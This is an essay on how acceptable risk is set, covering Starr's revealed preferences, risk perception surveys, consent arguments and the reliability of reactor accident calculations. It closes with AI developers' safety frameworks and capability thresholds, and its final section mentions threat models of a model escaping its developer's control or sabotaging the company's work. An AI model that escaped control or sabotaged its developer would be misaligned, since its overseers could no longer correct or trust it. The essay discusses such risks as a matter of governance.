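In 1969, Chauncey Starr, who later proposed a safety goal on behalf of the utilities' research institute, tried to find the acceptable level of risk in accident statistics. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he reasoned that society had already reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost by trial, error and correction, so an analyst could infer what people would tolerate by comparing death rates with benefits across many activities.

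Starr drew three tentative conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. Acceptable risk rose roughly with the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) repeated Starr's analysis with his own data and got different results. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points: cars, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, risk rose with the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks. The two curves crossed, so no fixed ratio separated them. Other points depended heavily on assumptions. Starr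 valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating what the economy would lose without it, but the industry's own output came to $100 at most.

Starr claimed less for the figures than some later users did. In *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (1970), published in The Washington Post, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg complained that Starr had used the deaths from conventional power, four a year for each million-kilowatt station, as a criterion for nuclear plants. He wrote that he could buy safer wiring for his home but was not sure where he could emigrate to escape a nuclear accident. Starr answered in a letter from UCLA (1970) that people use electricity at home whichever kind of plant produces it. He added that he had only described past trade-offs and had not tried to "establish or advocate social value criteria".

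That concession matters, because people may have put up with a risk only because they had no alternative. It is still plausible that people accept more danger when they choose it, but that doesn't establish how much more. HSE let workers face ten times the risk it allowed for the public, while Starr's ratio would have implied a factor closer to 1,000.

### The case for treating hazards alike

Even if past behaviour doesn't reveal the right level of risk, regulators might still do well to treat all hazards alike. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991) mentions in *Risk and Rationality* that American safety rules implied spending $30,000 for each life saved in cars and $5 million for each life saved in the steel industry, so the money spent to save one steelworker could have saved more than 160 motorists.

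Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued from such examples in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He thought public alarm, Congress's reaction and scientific uncertainty reinforced one another, so that agencies spent heavily to remove the last traces of some hazards and neglected others. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, partly protected from politics, to compare risks across agencies and direct effort to where it would save the most lives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein added in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that frightened people picture the worst outcome and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. He also thought that "involuntary" usually means costly to avoid or poorly understood, which regulators could consider directly. Døderlein, of Norway's atomic energy institute, had already put the expert's view more bluntly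 in *Nuclear Power as a Public Issue*, arguing that decisions based on the risks the public perceives will often be irrational and fail to reduce risk.

This is a good argument about how to spend a safety budget but a weaker one for imposing a risk. If the NRC doesn't make a reactor's owner install an expensive filter, the owner or its customers keep the money, and it isn't spent on crash barriers. Consistency doesn't determine the acceptable level of risk, since a government could achieve it by making roads as safe as reactors. Breyer's civil servants would have to choose that level without a vote. He expected the public to trust them once they had done a difficult job well. Spangler was less hopeful, warning that experts drive people further away when they treat the gap between their judgments and the public's as a reason for paternalism.

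### What people count besides deaths

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's premise by asking people directly. They gave a list of 30 activities and technologies to 76 people from a civic group, the League of Women Voters in Oregon. Some participants rated the risk of each item and others its benefit, scoring the lowest item 10 and the rest in proportion. Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, by what factor it should change. They also rated each item on nine scales, such as how voluntary the risk was and how much people dreaded it.

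The group judged that an activity should be safer in half of cases, and that its present risk was about right in only 40 percent. Starr's assumption that society had settled on acceptable levels of risk therefore did not hold for this group. Their judgments gave some support to his idea that people tolerate more risk for more benefit, but the correlation was weak.

In a related survey, students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of yearly deaths among the 30 items and the highest perceived risk. Shrader-Frechette reports that Fischhoff and colleagues concluded people were judging something besides the number of deaths, not just getting that number wrong. Slovic later called the most important part of it dread, a cluster of qualities that includes lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Experts can fairly reply that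 some of the dread may come from a factual belief that evidence could change. More than a quarter of the people in that survey expected at least 100,000 deaths from nuclear power in a particularly bad year, far more than the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of prompt deaths in its worst case.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The ranking of risks had hardly changed, and nuclear power still scored highest for dread and lowest for control. But respondents now judged that something should be safer only about 26 percent of the time, and the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Those who had rated the risks thought nuclear power should be 2.5 times safer and skiing 12 times safer. They were nearly content with the safety of handguns, even though they ranked them as the most dangerous item.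 Both samples were small, and the first was unusually liberal. Answers like these show that people care about more than the number of deaths, but a regulator could not derive a limit from them.

### Trans-science and the framing of the question

Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory promoted reactors throughout his career but thought that experts could not settle how safe they should be. His 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science* used the term "trans-science" for questions that one can ask of science but science cannot answer. To test directly whether a dose of 1.5 mSv raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, researchers would need about 8 billion mice. To measure an accident frequency of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, they would need to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Weinberg also included questions of value, such as whether to build a supersonic airliner, and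 thought that these had to be settled through politics when people disagree about the values.

Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, replied in a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science* that Weinberg had mixed questions nobody can ever answer with those that science can't answer yet. Better evidence could reduce disagreement about how often a reactor core will melt, but it could not establish that a neighbour should accept an extra 1 in 2 million chance of death because the roads are more dangerous.

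Weinberg admitted that public debate can make an unlikely accident sound plausible, and he thought this was partly why American designers had added one safety system after another. But he considered the result an advantage. Soviet engineers, who faced no such debate, had until recently built pressurised water reactors without containment. The economist Allen Kneese went further in *The Faustian Bargain*, published in Resources, arguing that neither physicists nor economists could legitimately decide to create such hazards and that Congress should make the decision openly.

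The British sociologist Brian Wynne sees a problem earlier in the process, when experts decide what the question is. His *Rationality and Ritual* (1982) examined the 1977 public inquiry into a plant for reprocessing used fuel at Windscale, in Cumbria. He argued that the inquiry had treated a dispute about trust in institutions and the kind of society people wanted as a dispute about facts that a judge could resolve. If the question is how a reactor's risk compares with that of traffic, an objector's doubts about the operator's honesty or the need for the plant are treated as irrelevant.

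Wynne later interviewed Cumbrian sheep farmers about the fallout from Chernobyl. Officials had told them that restrictions on selling sheep would last three weeks, an estimate based on how caesium behaves in clay soils. But the caesium stayed in the grass for years on the farmers' acid, peaty hills. Officials had not thought to ask the farmers, who knew how their land and animals differed from the experts' assumptions.

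The best reply to Wynne is that every decision needs some limits on its scope. A regulator can't reopen energy policy each time it considers a valve. Calculation and measurement are also useful, since scientists with instruments eventually found out where the caesium was. Wynne's argument is therefore stronger as an objection to settling the question before the public can speak than as an objection to calculating risks.

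### Consent and fair shares

Shrader-Frechette holds that imposing a hazard is ethical only if the people affected have given free, informed consent and receive compensation. A doctor may not give patients an experimental treatment without their consent, however poorly they understand statistics. She imagines a game of Russian roulette with a 1 in 17,000 chance of death, the same as the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the yearly chance of a core melt at a reactor. Someone with nothing to gain could sensibly refuse to play at any odds. She also asks why US law capped the industry's liability for an accident, then at $640 million, when property damage alone might reach $17 billion. If accidents were as unlikely as experts believed, full insurance should have cost little.

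But patients who refuse a treatment decide only for themselves, while a neighbour with a veto over a reactor decides for everyone who would use its electricity. Vetoing the reactor can also kill people, if a coal plant generates the electricity instead. And people constantly impose small risks on one another without asking, for example by driving past pedestrians.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a way to distinguish these cases. He would allow an imposed risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Pedestrians are at risk from other people's cars, but they also depend on roads for food, ambulances and buses. Comparing death rates is not enough to apply this test, because it leaves out who benefits. The risk may pass for residents who have cheap power and jobs at the plant, but probably not for Austrians living near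 Temelín, who share the danger and receive little in return.

Compensation could in principle correct this, but people don't always see it as fair payment. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste store. About 51 percent said they would accept it. When the researchers added an offer of money, the share fell to about 25 percent. Some residents seem to have been willing to accept the risk as a civic duty but objected to being paid for it.

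Shrader-Frechette proposes negotiation. She cites a citizens' task force in Tennessee that agreed on terms for a federal storage site for used nuclear fuel. The state's leaders still opposed the site, and Congress cancelled the plan in 1987. Negotiators therefore also have to settle whose consent counts. She still wants to keep calculation, and argues in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* that environmentalists can use it too.

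### One accident that kills 1,000

One accident that kills 1,000 people causes as many deaths as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. The argument for treating the two cases as equally bad is that each victim loses as much either way. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer discusses the related criticism that officials overreact to rare but conspicuous dangers and neglect voluntary ones.

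Shrader-Frechette replies that one large accident disrupts society more than many small ones. It can empty a town and overwhelm its hospitals. She mentions proposals to count n simultaneous deaths as n², so 1,000 deaths together would count as much as a million separate ones.

The choice of weight greatly affects a limit. Suppose a regulator allows an accident that kills 100 people to happen once in 100,000 years, close to the British limit for a single site, and wants larger accidents to contribute no more to the weighted total than this one does.

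| Weight given to n deaths | Limit for 1,000 deaths | Limit for 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| n to the power 1.2, as the NRC's advisory committee proposed | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 25 million |
| n² | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Aversion to large accidents can also conflict with fairness, as Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, showed in 1980. Suppose either one worker faces a 1 in 5 chance of death, or two workers each independently face a 1 in 10 chance. The average number of deaths is the same. Sharing the risk is fairer, but it means accepting a 1 in 100 chance that both workers die.

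Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no formula based on deaths alone would work, because an accident's harm to society also depends on what people learn from it. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly but changed the nuclear industry. It seems better to count evacuation, lost land and political disruption separately than to combine them in an exponent on the number of deaths. Then only people who still think 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, after counting those effects, would need to give large accidents extra weight.

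### What evidence could narrow the dispute

Deliberative panels can show whether people's objections survive good information. In 2017 South Korea's government asked 471 citizens whether to finish two half-built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. At the start, about 37 percent wanted to finish them and 36 percent were undecided. After studying the arguments and questioning experts, 59.5 percent voted to finish them, and the government complied. In a similar exercise in Japan in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, support for giving up nuclear power rose from about 33 to 47 percent among 285 participants. Information changes minds, but not always in the direction that experts or campaigners expect. Neither panel chose an acceptable accident frequency, though a future one could if its organisers explained what each proposed frequency would mean in evacuations and deaths.

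Surveys near plants are harder to interpret. Polls for the American nuclear industry have repeatedly found that most people living near a plant support it. But Shrader-Frechette cites an older national poll in which only 10 to 12 percent of Americans said they would choose to live within a mile of one. Familiarity may reassure people, or those who minded may have moved away and those who needed the jobs may have moved in. Researchers could separate these explanations by interviewing the same households before a plant opens and for years afterwards, including those who leave. They could also vary the benefits, how much say people have and the stated risk to find out which matters most.

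Such studies would show what people accept and why, but not how many residents must agree before the rest have to bear the risk, or how much a foreigner's objection should count. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the psychology, sociology and political science of risk perception and doubted that researchers could identify a socially acceptable threshold. A parliament or regulator that adopts such a threshold is making a choice, even if it takes the number from a table of road deaths.

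## Whether calculated accident frequencies can be trusted

A parliament could vote that no reactor may have a core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000 a year. Enforcing that limit requires knowing which reactors meet it, and no reactor runs for the thousands of years needed to measure such a low frequency directly. Regulators therefore rely on calculated frequencies. If a calculation is ten times too low, a plant can appear to meet the limit while exposing its neighbours to up to ten times the risk that parliament accepted.

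### The Reactor Safety Study

In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to discuss a study of how likely a major accident was. Rasmussen proposed to draw fault trees for thousands of components and fill them in from a growing body of operating data. Wellock reports that Hanauer was persuaded but wondered whether the AEC dared to attempt it. The AEC had a practical reason to go ahead, because it had to advise Congress on extending the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for accidents, and the cap was easier to defend if accidents were very rare.

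Rasmussen's team modelled Surry, a pressurised water reactor in Virginia, and Peach Bottom, a boiling-water reactor in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400, the team's final report, was published in October 1975 and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the country could expect a melt about once in 200 years with 100 reactors running. Shrader-Frechette uses 1 in 17,000, which is the study's estimate for pressurised water reactors.

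The reassuring results came from the later stages of the calculation, in which most meltdowns released little radioactive material into the air. In its announcement, the NRC put the chance that a person living near a reactor would be killed in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. It also said that reactors were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

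### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Representative Morris Udall, whose committee oversaw the NRC, had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC asked a group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to review the study. The group reported in September 1978 that fault trees and event trees, combined with adequate data, were the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the margins of error were "greatly understated". It found that the data were often inadequate, that the study team had no good way to quantify the chance of a single cause disabling several systems, and that some of the statistics were questionable. Lewis told the commissioners that the executive summary did not summarize the study and had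 been written to persuade the public that reactors were safe.

The commissioners accepted these findings in a policy statement of January 1979. They withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said they no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told the staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the original. The commissioners still supported wider use of PRA where the data were good enough. Their staff had searched for past decisions that relied on the study and found only three that needed another look. In one, the staff had used the study to confirm that plants' direct-current power supplies were safe enough.

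Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. One melt is compatible with many different accident rates, so it did little to settle whether 1 in 20,000 was right. But its causes, a stuck valve and misread instruments, supported Rasmussen's finding that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more dangerous than the sudden break of a large pipe, on which regulators had concentrated. The study's ranking of dangers had proved useful, even though the NRC had just disowned its estimate of the total risk.

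### From NUREG-1150 to SOARCA

The NRC's next large study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Where data were lacking, the analysts asked panels of experts for a range of values and carried those ranges through the calculation. The average core damage frequencies ran from 1 in 250,000 a year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 1 in 2,900 a year at Zion in Illinois. A single figure for a "typical" reactor, such as Rasmussen's, can therefore hide large differences between plants.

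The results for earthquakes show how much depended on the choice of experts. For Peach Bottom, the analysts used two sets of estimates of how often the ground would shake violently, one from a national laboratory and one from the utilities' research institute. They calculated that earthquakes would damage the core on average once in about 13,000 years with the laboratory's estimates and once in about 320,000 years with the institute's.

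In 2012 the NRC published the *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (SOARCA), which simulated selected accidents at the Surry and Peach Bottom plants in detail. SOARCA found that radioactive material would escape more slowly, and in smaller amounts, than earlier studies had assumed, and that the risk of prompt death was essentially zero because people would have time to leave. This is good evidence that older studies exaggerated the immediate harm from those accidents. But SOARCA selected accidents largely by their calculated frequency, and generally left out those below one in a million per reactor-year. It also modelled one reactor at a time, whereas three melted down in the same accident at Fukushima. Its reassuring results therefore depend partly on the calculated frequencies and can't show that those frequencies are right.

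### Counting the accidents

By January 2026 the world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. If each reactor had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, we would expect about two damaged cores over that time. The best-known list of damaged cores has five, or one per 4,110 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

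With so few accidents, luck has a large effect on the result, so statisticians give an interval. The upper end is the rate at which five or fewer accidents would have only a 2.5 percent chance of happening, and the lower end is the rate at which five or more would have the same chance. For five accidents, the interval runs from 1 in 1,760 to 1 in 12,660. The table shows how the result changes depending on which accidents and years are counted.

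| What is counted | Damaged cores or events | Rate per reactor-year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider list, with partial melts at three other reactors | 8 | 1 in 2,570 | 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 5,950 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three units at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,110 | 1 in 1,760 to 1 in 12,660 |
| The same without Chernobyl | 4 | 1 in 5,140 | 1 in 2,010 to 1 in 18,860 |
| The five, with Fukushima as one event | 3 | 1 in 6,850 | 1 in 2,340 to 1 in 33,200 |
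| Since 1990, three units at Fukushima | 3 | About 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 24,000 |
| Since 1990, Fukushima as one event | 1 | About 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 590,000 |

Only the wider list is clearly incompatible with the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of eight or more damaged cores by now would have been about 0.1 percent, compared with 6 percent for five or more and about a third for three or more. The world's reactors have probably done somewhat worse than the benchmark, but the record isn't enough to prove it.

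There are reasons for each way of counting. A limit per reactor-year applies to each reactor, so Fukushima should count as three. But the formula for the interval assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so the interval for five is too narrow. Someone asking how often the world will see a nuclear disaster would count Fukushima once. It is fair to leave Chernobyl out of an estimate for Western reactors, because its design had a dangerous instability that theirs lack. The other reactors of its type should then be excluded too, but they account for only a few percent of the total reactor-years. Starting in 1990 reflects newer practice but also excludes two of the three best-known accidents.

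The American record is even weaker evidence of whether American plants meet the benchmark. They have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one damaged core at a commercial plant of standard design, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. The absence of core melts since Fukushima does not prove much either. Reactors worldwide have run for about 5,800 reactor-years since the end of 2011 without one, but at a rate of 1 in 4,110 per reactor-year, there would be about a one in four chance of that happening by luck.

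### What the statistical studies add

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compiled the wider list of eight, which adds partial melts at two French reactors at Saint-Laurent and one at Greifswald in East Germany. He compared the record to the end of 2012 with manufacturers' figures for new designs, such as 1 in 1.4 million for the French EPR and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. Starting with no preference among possible rates, he calculated a probability of 4 in a trillion trillion that the true rate was as low as 1 in 10 million, the figure Indian officials gave for Russian-designed reactors. He found the result held even if safety had improved exponentially.

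Raju's calculation rules out a rate as low as 1 in 2 million for the reactors that have run. No manufacturer had claimed that rate for those reactors, and a new design could be much safer, but no operating experience supports the figure. Raju says there have been too few accidents to determine the true rate.

Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, where they explain the statistics, they give a 95 percent interval of 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. They predicted about three core melts worldwide over the following 25 years, with a range from fewer than one to nearly eight. Their list, like Raju's, includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and they count Fukushima as one accident. Their fourth accident is a 1967 melt near Dumfries, Scotland, that isn't on Raju's list, and they exclude his three partial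 melts. The estimate therefore depends on which accidents count as core melts, as well as on the statistical method.

They also tested whether the industry learns from experience, using minor accidents because there had been so few core melts. One list of accidents showed no clear improvement. In the other, the rate of accidents and incidents fell from about 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. But that list included 54 events in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. American plants may have more accidents, or American journalists and regulators may report more of them.

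*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) measured accidents by cost instead. It collected 174 events from published sources and counted the costs of cleanup, lost electricity and evacuation, plus $6 million for each death. The frequency of events costing over $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. After Three Mile Island the typical event also cost less, but the most expensive ones cost more, and Fukushima accounted for about 60 percent of the total cost.

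In their model, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times rarer. Farmer's line of 1967 would have required a release ten times larger to be about 32 times rarer. The two slopes aren't strictly comparable, because one measures cost in dollars and the other measures radioactive release in curies, but the gap suggests that very large accidents are a bigger part of the danger than Farmer meant to allow. The draft gave a 50 percent chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The published summary, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, used 216 events and changed the estimate to one such accident every 60 to 150 years.

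Critics object that such studies judge present reactors by past ones, even though every accident has led to changes. Simulators and emergency instructions improved after Three Mile Island, and after Fukushima designers provided for cooling without mains power. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem in every industry and still find stable patterns. Their reply is reasonable for ordinary incidents, which are numerous, but weaker for disasters, because that estimate rests on a handful of events and they acknowledge "tremendous" uncertainty about it.

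Near misses offer more data. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) analysed a large database of them and attributed 95 percent of the risk to causes outside the plant's own systems. However, they had to calculate how close each near miss came to a disaster, and they used PRA models to do it.

### Downer's argument

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that nobody can know in advance that a reactor is as reliable as regulators require. He and the physicist M. V. Ramana make this argument in *Empires built on sand* (2020).

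Engineers usually establish a machine's reliability by watching how often it fails. Reactors are too few and too varied for this, and a regulator must judge a new one before it runs. Engineers therefore infer its reliability from tests of its parts and a model of how the parts interact. An imperfect model is good enough for most purposes. A bridge with a generous safety margin, for example, will stand even if the theory is slightly wrong. But a claim that a reactor will fail less than once in a million years leaves almost no room for error in the model.

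Suppose an analyst calculates an accident frequency of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis has missed something that makes the true frequency 1 in 1,000. Taking both possibilities into account, the frequency is about 1 in 90,000. Nearly all of that figure comes from the possible mistake, so refining the original calculation would hardly change the result.

Fukushima is an example of such a mistake. The site had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion.

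In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), Downer argues that airliners are very safe despite their complexity because their makers have millions of flights to learn from and change their designs slowly. The AP1000 reactor, by contrast, departs from earlier practice to improve safety. If normal cooling fails, water flows by gravity from a tank in the roof onto the steel containment, and rising air carries away the heat. The system needs no pumps, which is an advantage if a plant loses power, as Fukushima did. But the industry has decades of experience with pumps and much less with this arrangement, so there is less evidence for part of the claimed improvement in safety.

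Downer also objects to the way experts explain accidents away. *Disowning Fukushima* (2013) describes accounts that treat the disaster as irrelevant to other plants or calculations. Some of these explanations are true. Chernobyl's design, for example, really was different. But if analysts remove every accident whose cause engineers have since corrected, the record will always make reactors look safe.

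Downer and Ramana's argument is strongest against very low calculated frequencies, but they go too far when they claim that reactors must be unreliable for the same reason that their reliability is unknowable. Engineers can add margins and barriers that protect against failures they never imagined, as the containment at Three Mile Island did. Downer and Ramana also write that accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. That is true of the lowest estimates, but Rasmussen's figure of 1 in 20,000 implies about one damaged core worldwide by now, and the usual count is five.

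### PRA as a way to find faults

Many engineers would concede much of this but reply that a PRA is mainly for finding weak points and deciding which to fix first. NUREG-1150 found that losing one cooling-water system at Zion could make the main pumps' seals leak and disable the emergency pumps needed to replace the lost water. The owner agreed to provide a backup water supply for the emergency pumps, which cut the plant's calculated core damage frequency by about four-fifths. The change was worth making even if the original figure of 1 in 2,900 was several times too high.

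Comparisons can also be more reliable than the total accident frequency. If an analyst overestimates how often the power fails, the error affects the estimated benefits of two proposed improvements to the emergency cooling in much the same way, so their ranking may still be correct. But the ranking can't account for a danger the model leaves out. If the analysis omits tsunamis, no one will compare the cost of a higher sea wall with that of a better pump.

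Wheatley and colleagues report a related defence that PRA specialists make against the statistical studies. Many PRAs covered only faults that begin inside the plant, or only normal operation, so the specialists think it unfair to test them against every accident. That answers the criticism of the analysts, but it doesn't justify a regulator comparing a partial figure with a limit on the whole risk. Around 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that American plant owners did their own calculations, which left out used-fuel pools and didn't have to meet any minimum NRC standards. The NRC has since endorsed industry standards for PRAs and independent peer review, which make the results easier to compare but don't supply missing knowledge about rare events.

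### Whether a plant has met its limit

Suppose a plant's calculated core damage frequency is 1 in 50,000 and its limit is 1 in 10,000. The analysts think the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below the calculated one, with a 5 percent chance that it is more than ten times the calculated one. If the possible frequencies follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as is typical, their average is about 1 in 19,000, and the chance that the plant exceeds its limit is about one in eight.

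The plant therefore passes if the regulator uses the central estimate or the average, as the NRC does for its safety goals. It fails if the regulator wants to be 95 percent sure, because the figure to compare with the limit is then 1 in 5,000. Whoever chooses the test decides how much risk from this uncertainty people near the plant must accept. A legislature that sets a limit without saying how sure the regulator must be leaves part of that decision to someone else. The Lewis group also criticised analysts for tending to make the range of uncertainty too narrow.

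Stricter limits are harder to check against experience. The world's 415 operating reactors would have to run for about 72 years without core damage to show, with 95 percent confidence and without relying on a model, that their average frequency of core damage was below 1 in 10,000 a year. Showing that it was below 1 in 100,000 would take more than 700 years. Experience can show that a calculation near 1 in 10,000 is badly wrong, but it can't do the same for the much smaller figures that manufacturers give for new designs.

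A regulator can still require a calculated frequency below a stated value, provided everyone understands that this tests the analysis and only indirectly the plant. Doubts about calculated frequencies led the commissioners to refuse in 1990 to license plants by them. The NRC's advisory committee had allowed for such doubts in 1980. According to the NRC's history of the safety goals, the committee thought sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures would make it difficult to show with great confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once fuel had melted, so that the neighbours' safety would not depend entirely on the estimated melt frequency being right.

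## Who sets the tolerable level of AI risk today

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, under policies they wrote and can change. A reactor regulator can compare a calculated accident frequency with a published figure, but no such figure exists for frontier models. By early December 2026, no elected body had stated what probability of an AI catastrophe it would tolerate. Some legislatures have defined how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and some require companies to explain how they assess the risk.

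The catastrophes at issue include an epidemic started with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make, a large cyberattack, and a model that escapes its developer's control. A risk threshold would set a probability and severity of harm above which nobody may develop or release a system. Developers have no record of such disasters to calculate a probability from, so they use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards.

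### The developers' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. The British and South Korean governments, which organised the summit, left the companies to choose the thresholds.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company now separates its own plans from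 its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk but Anthropic cannot.

The recommendations call for a developer to make a "strong argument" that, for example, using its models will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not give a probability for "strong" or "significantly". It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

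For now, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic adds little to a danger other developers already create.

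That argument is reasonable when one company makes it but troubling when a whole industry does. Suppose five developers each create a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. A sixth with the same risk can point out that it raises the total risk only from about 5 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, and the other five can each say the same. Requiring the board's approval involves more people in the decision, but nobody is responsible for the total risk.

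OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. An internal advisory group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, a model above certain thresholds can go to general release only after a governance body finds that its risk is acceptable. "Acceptable" is as open to interpretation there as "adequate" is in the US Atomic Energy Act, and the body that interprets it belongs to the company that wants to release the model.

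### From a test result to a release

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 shows how a capability threshold works in practice. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to identify how a model with bad goals might cause harm and explain how it had reduced the danger.

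The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. According to the system card, the technical report that came with the model, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

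Anthropic admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. On 10 February it therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor. The report called the risk "very low but not negligible". Publishing it went beyond what the threshold required. But a small group of employees had supplied the main evidence for the decision, their employer had a large commercial interest in it, and no outsider had to agree before the model was released.

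Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold. A model now crosses the new one if it could do the work of all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the speed of progress and is likely to increase it further. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one and increase the scale 81-fold. The company revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI is greatly speeding up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. That may be a sensible definition of runaway acceleration, and the company is open about how hard the definition has been to get right, but the developer can change the threshold as its models approach it.

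Outsiders have begun to check AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a research group, could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as objectors at Sizewell had to trust the electricity board's "closed expertise".

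The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when either a model crosses the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or the Trust asks for one. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval. They receive the report after the chief executive has approved it and have 30 days to comment, though the company hopes reviews will finish earlier in future.

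### Europe's acceptance criteria

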